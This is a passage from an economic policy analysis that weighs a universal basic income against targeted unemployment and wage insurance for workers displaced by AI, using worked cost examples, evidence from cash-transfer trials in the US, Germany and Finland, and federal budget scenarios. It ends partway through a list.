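A worker on $60,000 a year who is out of work for six months and then takes a job at $50,000 loses $45,000 in pay over two years, $30,000 while unemployed and $15,000 in the new job. Unemployment insurance at half pay would pay $15,000, and wage insurance for half of the pay gap in the new job would add $7,500, for a total of $22,500. A UBI of $1,000 a month would pay $24,000 before any tax.

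The totals are close, but the money arrives at different times. During the six months without a job, when a dollar is worth most to the worker by Baily and Chetty's rule, insurance pays $15,000 and the UBI pays $6,000. The UBI catches up later, when the worker has a salary again.

The results are also less similar for other people. This table applies the same rules, with no caps on the amounts and a limit of 26 weeks on unemployment benefits:

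| Over two years | Lost pay | Insurance | UBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 job, six months out of work, then $50,000 | $45,000 | $22,500 | $24,000 |
| $30,000 job, six months out of work, then $25,000 | $22,500 | $11,250 | $24,000 |
| $120,000 job, six months out of work, then $100,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 | $24,000 |
| $60,000 job, then two years out of work | $120,000 | $15,000 | $24,000 |
| No job loss | $0 | $0 | $24,000 |

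The UBI is better for low earners and for people who stay out of work, while insurance is better for high earners who find another job.

The largest difference is in cost. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 7.4 million Americans lost jobs between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.5 million a year. Insurance paying $22,500 to each person who lost a job would cost about $56 billion a year. A UBI paying $12,000 a year to about 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion, almost 60 times as much. Around 144 million people would have to lose their jobs every year before the insurance cost as much as the UBI.

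The comparison leaves out several things:

- States cap benefits and some stop them early. In a state that pays for 12 weeks, half pay comes to about $6,900, not $15,000.
- The worker would pay taxes towards either scheme, and much more towards the UBI.
- Many people would pay back their UI or UBI in part through tax, so the $3.2 trillion is a gross figure and not the final burden on taxpayers.
- States already pay for some of this unemployment insurance, so less than $56 billion would be new spending.
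- A husband or wife would also receive the UBI, which adds another $24,000 over the two years.
- The UBI would continue after two years. Under TAA's rules, wage insurance would pay another $2,500 and then stop, though the loss of pay could last for decades.
- More generous insurance could lengthen job searches or make employers readier to lay people off.

None of these comes close to closing a $3 trillion gap, but the example shows why a displaced worker might reasonably prefer the UBI, especially if other people paid for it.

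### The case for targeting

Economists who favour targeting argue that a given amount of money does more good if it goes to people who have suffered losses or have low incomes. Melissa Kearney and Magne Mogstad made this case against a UBI in 2019. They noted that its supporters worry about different problems, including inequality, complicated benefits and the loss of jobs to technology, and argued that other policies would address them better.

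In the same year, Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein examined who would gain if a UBI replaced existing American benefits. According to Dynan and colleagues' summary of their findings, much more of the money would go to households with no children, elderly or disabled members, and money would shift from poor households to middle-income ones. Suppose ten out of 100 adults are disabled, and those ten each receive $15,000 a year. If the government divided the same $150,000 equally among all 100, everyone would get $1,500. The ten would lose $13,500 each, and the other 90 would gain $1,500 each. Paying $15,000 to all 100 would protect the ten but cost ten times as much.

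Pensioners could lose too. Dynan and colleagues note that $15,000 a year is less than two-thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit, so the average retired worker would lose over $7,500 a year if a UBI of that size replaced that benefit. The worker in the example would lose $9,000 during six months out of work if the $1,000 UBI replaced unemployment insurance. A government can avoid all these losses by paying the UBI on top of existing benefits, but then it can't fund the UBI by cutting them.

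Targeting also has a practical advantage. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, the economist Martha Gimbel points out that every state already has unemployment insurance, whereas a UBI would need a huge budget and a new delivery system. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts that the effects of AI will be uneven and calls for targeted policies that can adapt.

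Those who prefer targeted help can still favor acting now. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses does not justify delaying help for workers.

### Where insurance falls short

Insurance often works much worse in practice than in the example, as supporters of a UBI can point out. But most of its faults are reasons to broaden insurance rather than to pay everyone.

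One objection is that nobody can certify that AI caused a job loss. Suppose a bank closes a branch after customers start to use an AI assistant, interest rates change and the rent goes up. No investigator could say which of these caused the cashiers to lose their jobs. Investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance could demand confidential company records, but they still had to use their own judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved about 61 per cent of petitions. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed that the Department of Labor keep a list of occupations affected by automation, but someone in a listed occupation can still lose a job for other reasons.

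This is a good argument against a special programme for the victims of AI, but ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't depend on why an employer had too little work, and wage insurance could work the same way. To limit the cost, Dynan and colleagues suggest restricting it to job losses that show signs of lasting structural change, such as mass layoffs, shrinking occupations or large falls in pay. Ignoring the cause would also be fairer, since a cashier who loses a job because the shop's rent went up has the same bills as one replaced by a machine.

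A more serious problem is that insurance misses many people who have no job to lose or no employer to pay the tax. The graduates whom firms have stopped hiring usually haven't earned enough to qualify. Most freelancers and other self-employed people don't qualify either. There were about 16.5 million self-employed people in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*.

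Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to many self-employed workers in 2020, which helped raise the share of unemployed people receiving benefits to as much as 88 per cent nationally. The share was 90 per cent in California but only 25 per cent in Florida. Equitable Growth also discusses a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but don't qualify for insurance. It would help a graduate without paying everyone who has a job.

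The allowance would work less well for the self-employed. If a freelance illustrator has two commissions in March and none in April, it is hard to say whether the illustrator is unemployed or having a slow month. An unconditional payment has the advantage that nobody has to decide. But a payment without a work test could still depend on income, as a negative income tax does, so this advantage supports dropping the work test more than it supports paying everyone.

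Unemployment benefits also run out. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, many recipients had found no job by the time their benefits ended, even though Congress had extended them, and their households then cut spending sharply. Longer benefits would help, but they would slow job searches to some extent, because people search harder as the end approaches. Wage insurance could also last longer than two years. Since the loss of pay can last for 20 years, a permanent UBI would fit the problem better than a two-year programme, but so would permanent support for people on low pay.

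Equitable Growth reports that almost 75 per cent of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022. Some would have been turned down, but others were confused by the rules or put off by the application. TAA reached even fewer people. Only about half of eligible workers in one survey knew about its wage insurance, and just over 30,000 received it between 2009 and 2021. Equitable Growth (2026) concludes from TAA's history that help must match the size of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers choose their own path.

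Universal payments have a clear advantage here. If everyone receives $1,000 on the first of the month, nobody has to apply or prove eligibility after losing a job. The government can later recover the payment through taxes from people who kept their salaries. A negative income tax needs up-to-date income information to respond as quickly, and Americans file tax returns only once a year. Simpler forms and automatic enrolment could narrow the gap, since employers already report wages to the states every quarter. But even those records would arrive several weeks too late for someone with rent due within days.

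Finally, losses are hard to predict, so a programme that chose recipients in advance would often pay the wrong people. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre rate as highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt would cost about $73 billion a year, although many would never lose their jobs. A UBI avoids this problem, but so does wage insurance, which pays only after a worker's earnings have fallen and in proportion to the loss.

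Some people object to paying workers in proportion to their lost earnings. If two colleagues earn $50,000 and one of them used to earn $60,000, wage insurance gives that one $5,000 a year, while a flat payment gives both the same amount. Which is fairer depends on whether the purpose is to protect what people had or to make sure that everyone has enough. Dynan and colleagues suggest that workers could fund wage insurance through their own contributions, so that they would be insuring themselves.

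### If job loss became widespread and permanent

The case for insurance assumes that most people have jobs most of the time. If unemployment rises, fewer workers have to support more claimants. When a fraction u of workers is unemployed and benefits replace half of their pay, the payroll tax needed to cover the benefits is:

tax rate = 0.5 × u / (1 − u)

If all unemployed people claimed benefits, the payroll tax rate needed to fund them would be 2 per cent at 4 per cent unemployment, 12.5 per cent at 20 per cent unemployment and 50 per cent at 50 per cent unemployment. But the government could pay the same benefits out of taxes on profits or wealth. A shrinking payroll is therefore a reason to change the tax, and a UBI funded by payroll taxes would have the same problem.

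Scarce jobs also weaken the case for making people search. An unemployed person who searches harder can find work sooner when there are plenty of vacancies, but when there are ten applicants for each one, searching harder mostly affects which of them gets the job. Dynan and colleagues cite Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, who find that benefits should replace more of people's pay when jobs are scarce. If jobs were permanently scarce, it would make little sense to end benefits after 26 weeks, and wage insurance would pay nothing to someone who never found another job.

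All of this supports unconditional payments to people without work, but not yet to people who have jobs. In the most severe of four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues examine, unemployment is 2 percentage points higher after 30 years, the share of people in the labour force is 4 points lower, and GDP is about 35 per cent higher. This is the only scenario in which they add a UBI to the possible responses, alongside public jobs, higher taxes on capital and public ownership of company shares. Yet the great majority of workers still have jobs and their living standards hardly change, so a permanent benefit for those without work would cover the losses.

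In that scenario, a UBI would have another purpose, which is to spread the gains. All the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, so workers who keep their jobs get none of it. The argument for paying them a share is an argument for a dividend rather than compensation. Ioana Marinescu, an economist whom Dynan and colleagues cite, proposes adjustment assistance like TAA for people who lose jobs and a separate UBI, funded by a tax on the digital economy, to deal with the shift in incomes. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also describes a future in which AI substitutes for human labour in general, and treats sharing the gains as the main problem in that future.

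The extra cost of paying everyone falls as more people need help. If 10 per cent of adults need a payment, paying everyone costs ten times as much as paying only them. If 50 per cent need it, paying everyone costs twice as much, and at 80 per cent, only a quarter more. At that point it might not be worth running a system to find the other 20 per cent, especially if the government could tax the money back. Insurance against lost wages would also make less sense over time, because more and more adults would never have had a wage to insure.

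The case for a universal payment depends on how many people lose their livelihoods and how long the losses last. If 5 per cent of workers never work again, they need permanent support, but the government can still identify them and direct support to them. If most people can't earn a living, a universal payment becomes the simpler policy.

Governments don't have to decide now which of these futures to expect. Dynan and colleagues suggest laws with automatic triggers. A new version of TAA, for example, would start if unemployment stayed above a set level. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes similar triggers for unemployment benefits, along with federal wage insurance.

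A badly chosen trigger could fail when people need it most. Since 1970 the United States has had a programme that extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but its triggers have worked so poorly that Congress has stepped in nine times with temporary extensions. A trigger based on unemployment would also miss people who give up looking for work. The share of adults in work, adjusted for population ageing, would be a better measure.

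## How unconditional payments affect work

Wage insurance brought displaced workers back into jobs about three months sooner, because it paid them nothing until they had one. A UBI would pay everyone, whether or not they worked. If many people worked less as a result, the country would produce less and collect less tax to fund the payments. Since 2017, governments and charities have run more than a hundred trials of unconditional payments, but nearly all can measure only some of the effects a UBI would have.

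### The income effect and the substitution effect

Suppose someone earns $20 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year, and a charity starts paying them another $12,000 a year. They can now afford to work less, and economists call the resulting change in work the income effect. The payment doesn't change the reward for an extra hour of work, which is still $20.

A government that paid everyone $12,000 would have to raise the money. Suppose it did so with an extra 30 per cent tax on earnings. This worker would pay $12,000 in tax, receive $12,000 and end up with $40,000, as before. There would no longer be an income effect, but an extra hour of work would pay only $14, so taking that hour off would cost the worker less. The response to this lower reward is called the substitution effect.

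For people who earn more, the two effects pull in opposite directions:

| Earnings | Income in a trial | Income with a UBI and the tax | Income effect of the UBI | Substitution effect of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $32,000 | $26,000 | Less work | Less work |
| $40,000 | $52,000 | $40,000 | None | Less work |
| $80,000 | $92,000 | $68,000 | More work | Less work |

The tax rate is only an illustration, and the table leaves out existing taxes. A trial that uses donated money shows how people respond to the incomes in the second column. It can't show whether the person on $80,000 would work more to make up for losing $12,000, or less because each hour pays less.

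The substitution effect can also encourage work if a basic income, which people keep when they take a job, replaces benefits they would lose.

### A thousand people on $1,000 a month

Two charities ran the most informative American trial, in Illinois and Texas, partly funded by Sam Altman. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes up to three times the poverty line (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, working paper, 2024, revised January 2026). A random draw gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which helped keep them in the study. Average household income was about $29,900 a year at the start, so the larger payment raised it by 40 per cent.

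| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in work | 63 per cent | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Hours of work per week | 30.3 | 1.3 lower |
| Yearly income without the payments | About $33,500 | About $1,800 lower |
| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | 0.8 months longer |

About 59 in 100 recipients had a job, whereas 63 would have had one without the money. Incomes rose in both groups, but the recipients' own incomes rose less.

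The 4.1-point estimate combines two sources with different results. Employment was 2.3 points lower among recipients in surveys and 6.6 points lower in employers' reports to the state. Employers' reports leave out much freelance and gig work, and the researchers could match only some of the participants to them. However, there was no sign that recipients had moved into gig work, a shift that would have explained the difference. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at 3.9 points.

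Partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, leaving it about 72 cents better off. In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found that the combined income of the other members of these households fell by about $1,700 a year. These members were also more likely to be in education or training, which could raise their pay later.

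The trial gave little support to the argument, often made by supporters of unconditional payments, that security lets people hold out for a better job, study or start a business. Recipients' jobs were no better on any of the many measures Vivalt and colleagues used, and the data rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so was not clearly higher. They were no more likely to earn a degree, although those in their twenties may have studied somewhat more. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Their wellbeing improved in the first year, but by the second the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

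*Key Findings*, by OpenResearch, the organisation behind the study, presents the fall in work as greater freedom to work fewer hours or hold fewer jobs. Vivalt and colleagues agree that policymakers should consider how much people value time away from work. They calculate that lower earnings reduced tax revenue by only about 4 cents for every dollar paid out, because recipients earned little and faced low tax rates.

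Payments that depend on work have had different effects. Vivalt and colleagues cite Paycheck Plus, a programme that topped up the wages of low earners without dependent children. In New York it raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points in its second and third years. In Atlanta the gain was about 1 point, which could be due to chance. These results are a reason to prefer a wage subsidy to an unconditional payment if the aim is to get people back into jobs and there are jobs for them to take.

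### What a sample of 107 can rule out

A German trial is often cited as evidence that people don't stop working when they receive a basic income. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, compared them with 1,580 similar people who weren't paid. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had personal incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month when they applied. The researchers grouped similar applicants into blocks and chose recipients at random within each block, which makes the comparison more precise.

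The confidence intervals below, which follow from the paper's standard errors, give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | −0.3 points | −5.2 to +4.6 |
| Employed full-time | −5.1 points | −10.4 to +0.2 |
| Employed part-time | +3.0 points | −3.1 to +9.1 |
| Hours of work per week | −1.3 | −3.3 to +0.6 |
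| In training or education | +2.6 points | −2.7 to +7.9 |

The best estimate is that employment didn't change and that a few people went from full-time to part-time work. But the German interval for employment also includes the American estimate of −4.1 points, so the German data are consistent with either no effect or one that large. Bernhard and colleagues write that nobody became unemployed because of the payments, but their sample is too small to establish that.

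The two trials agree more closely on hours. Both estimate that the payments reduced work by 1.3 hours a week, but only the American estimate, which comes from a trial with over nine times as many recipients, is statistically distinguishable from zero. The German recipients lived alone, so their trial couldn't measure how partners respond. In the American trial, partners' responses roughly doubled the loss of working hours.

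Bernhard and colleagues had expected recipients to move to more pleasant jobs, even at lower pay. They found no increase in job changes, and recipients sent about 1.0 applications every six months, compared with 1.5 in the control group. Lower tax and social insurance payments would have cost the government about €94 a month per recipient, or 8 per cent of the unconditional payment, though the true cost could be from nothing to about 19 per cent.

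### Compton, Alaska and Finland

A programme in Compton, near Los Angeles, paid 695 low-income households an average of about $500 a month for two years. *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compares them with 1,402 households that received nothing. After 18 months, people who had worked full-time at the start were working as much as before. Among those who had worked part-time, labour market participation was 13 percentage points lower. For a part-time worker earning $1,000 a month, $500 would replace half their pay, and giving up a small job may also save on childcare and travel.

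Household spending in Compton also fell, according to the Jain Family Institute's summary of the trial. There were signs that recipients used the money to pay off debts, which may explain the drop. The survey had 1,074 respondents, about half the number of households in the trial, so the results are less certain than the number of recipients suggests.

The trials in Compton, Germany, Illinois and Texas all had an end date and selected recipients by income. Alaska's dividend has no end date or income test. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly share of the returns on its oil wealth. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with that in a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. Bernhard and colleagues summarise the result as no effect on employment and a 1.8 percentage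 point increase in part-time work.

Because everybody in Alaska gets the money, the comparison includes effects that a small trial misses. For example, if residents spend their dividends in local shops, the shops may hire more staff, which could offset a fall in the number of people who want to work. But the dividend is small ($1,606 in 2019) and is funded by oil revenue rather than a tax on earnings. A payment seven times as large, funded by income tax, could have quite different effects.

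Another study of Alaska, by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn, did find that people worked less. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) cites income elasticities from their work as negative as −0.14 to −0.18. An income elasticity is the percentage change in work when income rises by 1 per cent. At these elasticities, a household whose income rises by 3 per cent because of the dividend would work about half a per cent less, a change that a comparison between states could easily miss.

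Finland's trial came closest to testing a basic income on displaced workers. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, let them keep it if they found work, and no longer required them to look for a job. The payment replaced a basic unemployment benefit of about the same size, so recipients were hardly richer while they were unemployed, but they gained much more from taking a job. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), whose study Bernhard and colleagues cite, found no effect on employment.

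This result counts against the common predictions that dropping the job-search requirement would noticeably reduce employment and that a larger reward for working would noticeably raise it. However, the trial made both changes at once, so it can't show whether their effects cancelled out. The participants also received only the flat-rate benefit, while Finns who lose a job they have held for years usually get benefits based on their old pay. The trial is therefore better evidence about the long-term unemployed than about an office worker whose department has just closed.

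### Why reviews of the American pilots disagree

Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 122 guaranteed-income pilot programs in the United States between 2017 and 2025. The programs paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 of the programs chose recipients at random and published results on employment. Across those 30, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but the median change was a fall of 0.5 points. The results ranged from a fall of 19 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver.

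In September 2026 the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that has funded some of the pilots, reached a much more positive conclusion. Its review of more than 40 pilots, *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*, concludes that cash strengthens employment and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes with relevant findings.

The reviews differ partly because they measure different things, as their accounts of the same pilots show:

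| Pilot | Economic Security Project | Corinth and Mayhew's effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Arlington, Virginia | Median pay rose 36 per cent, against 9 per cent in the control group | +12 points |
| Ithaca, New York | Full-time employment rose 10 points in a year | 0 |
| Shreveport, Louisiana | Participants gave up extra jobs or overtime to care for children | −10 points |
| Illinois and Texas | Single parents were less likely to have two jobs | −4.1 points |

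The two accounts of Ithaca can both be right, because people may have moved from part-time to full-time work without changing the number who had a job. The account of Illinois and Texas is harder to defend because it leaves out the fall in employment. Vivalt and colleagues also found that the reduction in work among recipients overall came mostly from people leaving their main job, not a second or third one.

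The Economic Security Project also mixes randomised trials with participants' own reports and before-and-after figures from a pilot. In Seattle, for example, employment among participants rose from 37 to 66 per cent during the programme. As with retraining, some participants would have found work anyway, so without a control group nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the payments.

Random assignment doesn't make a small trial precise. Take a pilot with 110 recipients and 132 controls, which is typical of Corinth and Mayhew's list, and suppose that about half the people in each group have jobs. The standard error of the difference between the groups is roughly:

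√(0.5 × 0.5 / 110 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 132) = 0.065

The margin of error is about twice that, or 13 percentage points. If the true effect were −4 points, as in Illinois and Texas, about one such pilot in four would show a rise in employment by chance. A 7-point increase in a city trial of this size is therefore very weak evidence about how the payments affect employment.

Larger samples reduce this problem. Four pilots in the review had more than 500 recipients each, and together they included more than half of all recipients. Their results are closer together: −5 points in Compton, −4.1 in Illinois and Texas, −4 in Los Angeles and +0.2 in Chelsea, Massachusetts. The average for these four is −3.2. The headline average of +0.8 gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as the Los Angeles pilot, which had 3,202. Weighting Corinth and Mayhew's figures by the number of recipients changes the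 headline average to −0.4.

A large sample doesn't prevent bias if many people drop out and those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose the payments have no effect, and half the people in both the recipient and control groups have jobs. If 80 per cent of recipients answer the final survey, whether or not they work, half of those who answer will have jobs. But if 80 per cent of controls with jobs answer and only 50 per cent of those without, 62 per cent of the controls who answer will have jobs. The payments will then appear to have cut employment by 12 points. If jobless recipients had been the ones less likely to answer, the payments would appear to have raised employment.

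The pilots in the review lost an average of 37 per cent of their participants, and the Los Angeles pilot lost 55 per cent. But in the Illinois and Texas trial, 96 per cent were still answering the main survey after two and a half years. That trial therefore deserves more weight than the average of all 30 pilots, and more than the Los Angeles or Compton pilots, despite their similar results.

The 26 smaller pilots have an average effect of about +1.4 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them and the large pilots, since random errors mostly cancel out in an average. Drop-outs may account for some of it, but recipients in most pilots were also poorer than those in Illinois and Texas. Both Vivalt and colleagues and Corinth and Mayhew find that people with lower incomes reduce their work less. For a very poor parent, $500 might pay for the car repair that makes a job possible.

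Pilots that Google helped fund in the San Francisco Bay Area have attracted attention because of the company's role in AI. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) interviews a reporter who followed recipients of about $1,300 a month for a year. One of them supported a toddler, her mother and her sister while attending community college. The interview gives no employment results. In 2024, Business Insider's *Google is co-funding a guaranteed basic income trial* described a Bay Area trial that would pay 225 families $1,000 a month and another 225 families $50. It enrols families on the verge of homelessness over five years and tests whether the money helps them find lasting housing, so it isn't designed to find out what workers displaced by AI would do.

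### Adding the taxes

Economists can't test a nationwide tax in a randomized trial, so they build models of the economy in which households decide how much to work, save and learn. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (André Luduvice, 2021) models two versions of an American UBI. One replaces existing income support at the same total cost and changes labour supply only moderately. The other pays $1,000 a month, which requires a much higher tax on consumption and reduces labour supply and output.

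Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, also model education and the time and money that parents invest in their children. In their model, higher taxes make skills less rewarding, so people acquire fewer of them and later generations are worse off. A three-year trial could not detect this because recipients' children would still be at school. The size of such effects depends on the model's assumptions, including which tax funds the UBI.

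In the Illinois and Texas trials, household earnings fell by about 28 cents for every dollar paid out. With an extra 30 per cent tax on earnings, that fall could cost the government about 8 cents of each dollar, on top of the 4 cents Vivalt and colleagues calculate. The substitution effect of the higher tax would also lead some people to work less, including many who gain nothing overall from the UBI.

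But the income effect would encourage people who paid more in tax than they received to work more. Vivalt and colleagues point out that this increase wouldn't simply cancel out the fall in work among people who gained. In their trial, recipients with higher incomes responded more strongly to extra money, so taking $1,000 from a well-paid person might increase work by more than giving $1,000 to a poor person reduces it. Whether this outweighed the substitution effect would depend on the tax.

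Wages could also change if all workers had a basic income. In Germany, the 107 people who had one were too few to give employers a reason to change pay. In Bernhard and colleagues' model, workers who all had a basic income could refuse bad offers more easily and bargain for higher pay, or employers could offer less because their staff had another income. If enough people left low-paid jobs, employers might also have to raise wages, which would draw some of them back.

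### If jobs were scarce

None of these trials selected people because they had lost jobs to technology. The participants in the Illinois and Texas trial were 40 or younger at the start, while many of the workers with the largest losses after a layoff are older and had spent years with one employer. Only 58 per cent of the participants had a job when they joined. Employers were also competing for low-paid staff during the trial, so recipients who left a job could expect to find another.

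The payments were temporary, so the results are harder to apply to a permanent UBI. Few people would abandon a career for three years of payments if they feared they couldn't return to it. In the final year, recipients in Illinois and Texas searched more actively for work, and the gap in employment seemed to narrow. With a permanent income, more of them might have stayed out of work. Corinth and Mayhew point out that attitudes to work could also change if everyone received the money.

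However, the trial's short duration may matter less than economic theory suggests. Participants saved very little of the money and seem to have treated it as ordinary income, as they might treat a permanent payment. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that people who planned ahead would have saved about 90 per cent of it for the years after the trial. Baby's First Years, an American trial that pays low-income mothers $333 a month for more than six years, has found no effect on their employment, though its payments are only a third as large.

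The evidence is weakest for payments large enough to replace a salary. The pilots that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed paid about $4,000 to $12,000 a year. The elasticity of −0.18 for Illinois and Texas implies that a 40 per cent rise in income reduces employment by about 7 per cent. The same elasticity would imply a 36 per cent fall under a "universal high income" that tripled what people live on, but nobody has tested whether the relationship holds that far. For example, most people might keep their jobs until the payments were enough to live on, and then leave in large numbers.

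A fall in labour supply also does less damage when there are too few jobs. Suppose 100 people want to work and there are only 90 jobs. If four workers quit because of a basic income, employers can replace them with four of the ten unemployed people. Employment stays at 90, output and tax revenue barely change, and six people are looking for work instead of ten. If there had been 100 jobs, the same four departures would have left four jobs empty.

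When a UBI leads people to work less, the unemployed can fill the gap only if they can do those jobs. An unemployed office clerk can't replace an electrician who cuts back to three days a week. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, many cognitive workers are unemployed while wages elsewhere rise. A UBI would then encourage some people to work less in the occupations that were short of staff, while payments only to people without work would not.

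While American unemployment is low, a worker who leaves a job is likely to be missed, and the reduction in work in Illinois and Texas is a real drawback. If labour were not scarce anywhere, there would be little reason to worry that a basic income reduced the number of people who wanted to work. The Finnish result would also be easier to explain, since neither a larger reward for working nor a duty to search for work creates a vacancy.

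## What a basic income costs and who would pay

Step 6 of the argument is that governments can afford a basic income. Estimates of the annual cost in the United States range from under $1 trillion to over $5 trillion for payments of similar size. The low estimates include only the money that would move from some people to others, while the high ones include everything the government would pay out.

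### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of a UBI is the payment multiplied by the number of people who get it. The net cost leaves out the money that people receive and then pay straight back in tax. Suppose a country with four inhabitants adopts the $12,000 UBI and 30 per cent tax on earnings from the earlier example:

| Earnings | UBI | Tax | Gain or loss | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
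| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 | $82,000 |

The gross cost is $48,000, and the tax raises all of it. The net cost is $18,000, which is what the highest earner loses and the two lowest earners together gain after the tax and the payments.

A negative income tax that guarantees $12,000 and withdraws 30 cents for every dollar of earnings leads to the same final incomes. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone on $20,000 gets $6,000, and the payment reaches zero at $40,000. Above that, people pay 30 per cent of whatever they earn over $40,000, which is $18,000 for the person on $100,000. Under both systems:

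final income = $12,000 + 0.7 × earnings

It is therefore inconsistent to reject the UBI for costing $48,000 but support the negative income tax for costing $18,000. Supporters of a UBI also can't claim that it gives poor people more than the negative income tax does.

The equivalence leaves other disagreements open. Both systems take 30 cents of each additional dollar that anyone earns, and the net cost doesn't measure how much less people would work because of this. The UBI still has the advantage of paying quickly and without an application, but it makes the government's budget look much larger, and voters may reject a 30 per cent tax even if most of them would get their money back. The two systems are also equivalent only if the government funds the UBI with the same tax on earnings. If it taxed land or profits instead, different people would pay.

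### From $5 trillion to $784 billion

Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying $15,000 a year to every American would cost more than $5 trillion gross, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest.

Estimates of net cost are far lower. *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom* (Widerquist and Arndt, 2023) puts the net cost of a roughly poverty-level UBI in Britain at about £45 billion a year, or 2 per cent of GDP. For a UBI of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child in the United States, the same approach gives a net cost of about $784 billion, or 2.7 per cent of the country's 2024 GDP of $29.3 trillion. The gross cost would be $4.86 trillion.

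The American calculation gets from the gross to the net figure by adding a 50 per cent surtax on all other household income, which stops once a household has paid back its whole UBI. A single person breaks even at an income of $32,000 and a couple with two children at $96,000. About two-thirds of Americans live in households that pay everything back. The other 130 million come out ahead, but most of their households pay back part of what they get. Repayments total about $4.1 trillion, and other taxes would have to cover the remaining $784 billion.

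The net figure better measures how much the UBI would redistribute, but it is this low only because the surtax is so high. A single worker on $30,000 who already pays 7.65 per cent in payroll tax and 12 per cent in income tax would keep about 30 cents of each additional dollar. With a surtax of 30 per cent, the same worker would keep 50 cents, but single people would break even at about $53,000 instead of $32,000. More people would gain from the UBI, and the net cost would be higher.

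The calculation also assumes that nobody works less. It applies the surtax to existing benefits, so a pensioner with $16,000 from Social Security would pay back half of the UBI. Because it pools household income, it counts a lawyer's spouse as gaining nothing, even if the spouse has no income of their own.

The net cost rises faster than the payment. Raising the payments by 50 percent, to $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child, would make the net cost almost two and a half times as high, at $1.93 trillion, because many more households would be below the break-even point. A payment large enough to replace a middle-class wage would therefore be much harder to afford than one at the poverty line.

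Even the poverty-line payment would have a net cost about 14 times the $56 billion a year that unemployment and wage insurance cost in the earlier example. But it would lift nearly 36 million people out of poverty, most of whom haven't recently lost a job.

Job losses would make a UBI more expensive, because people without earnings pay nothing back. If the person on $40,000 in the table lost their job to a machine, total earnings would fall from $160,000 to $120,000, and the tax rate would have to rise from 30 to 40 per cent. But if the machine's owner received that $40,000 as profit and the government also taxed profits at 30 per cent, it could pay for the UBI without raising the rate. In practice, governments often tax profits more lightly than wages.

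### Why growth that goes to capital brings in less tax

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI would affect the American federal budget in four scenarios, but they don't say how likely each one is. They start from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056.

| Scenario | Additional productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the additional income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
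|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth | 49 points lower |
| 3. Old jobs go, new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2 per cent | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth | 49 points lower |
| 4. Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6 per cent | Only capital owners in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

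In the fourth scenario, productivity growth speeds up by twice as much as in the second, yet debt falls by the same amount, because the government collects only about 15 cents of each additional dollar of capital income. The average federal tax rate for the top fifth of households is 25.9 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is a rough estimate:

- New investments that earn just enough to be worth making face a tax rate of about 10 per cent, partly because companies can deduct their costs generously.
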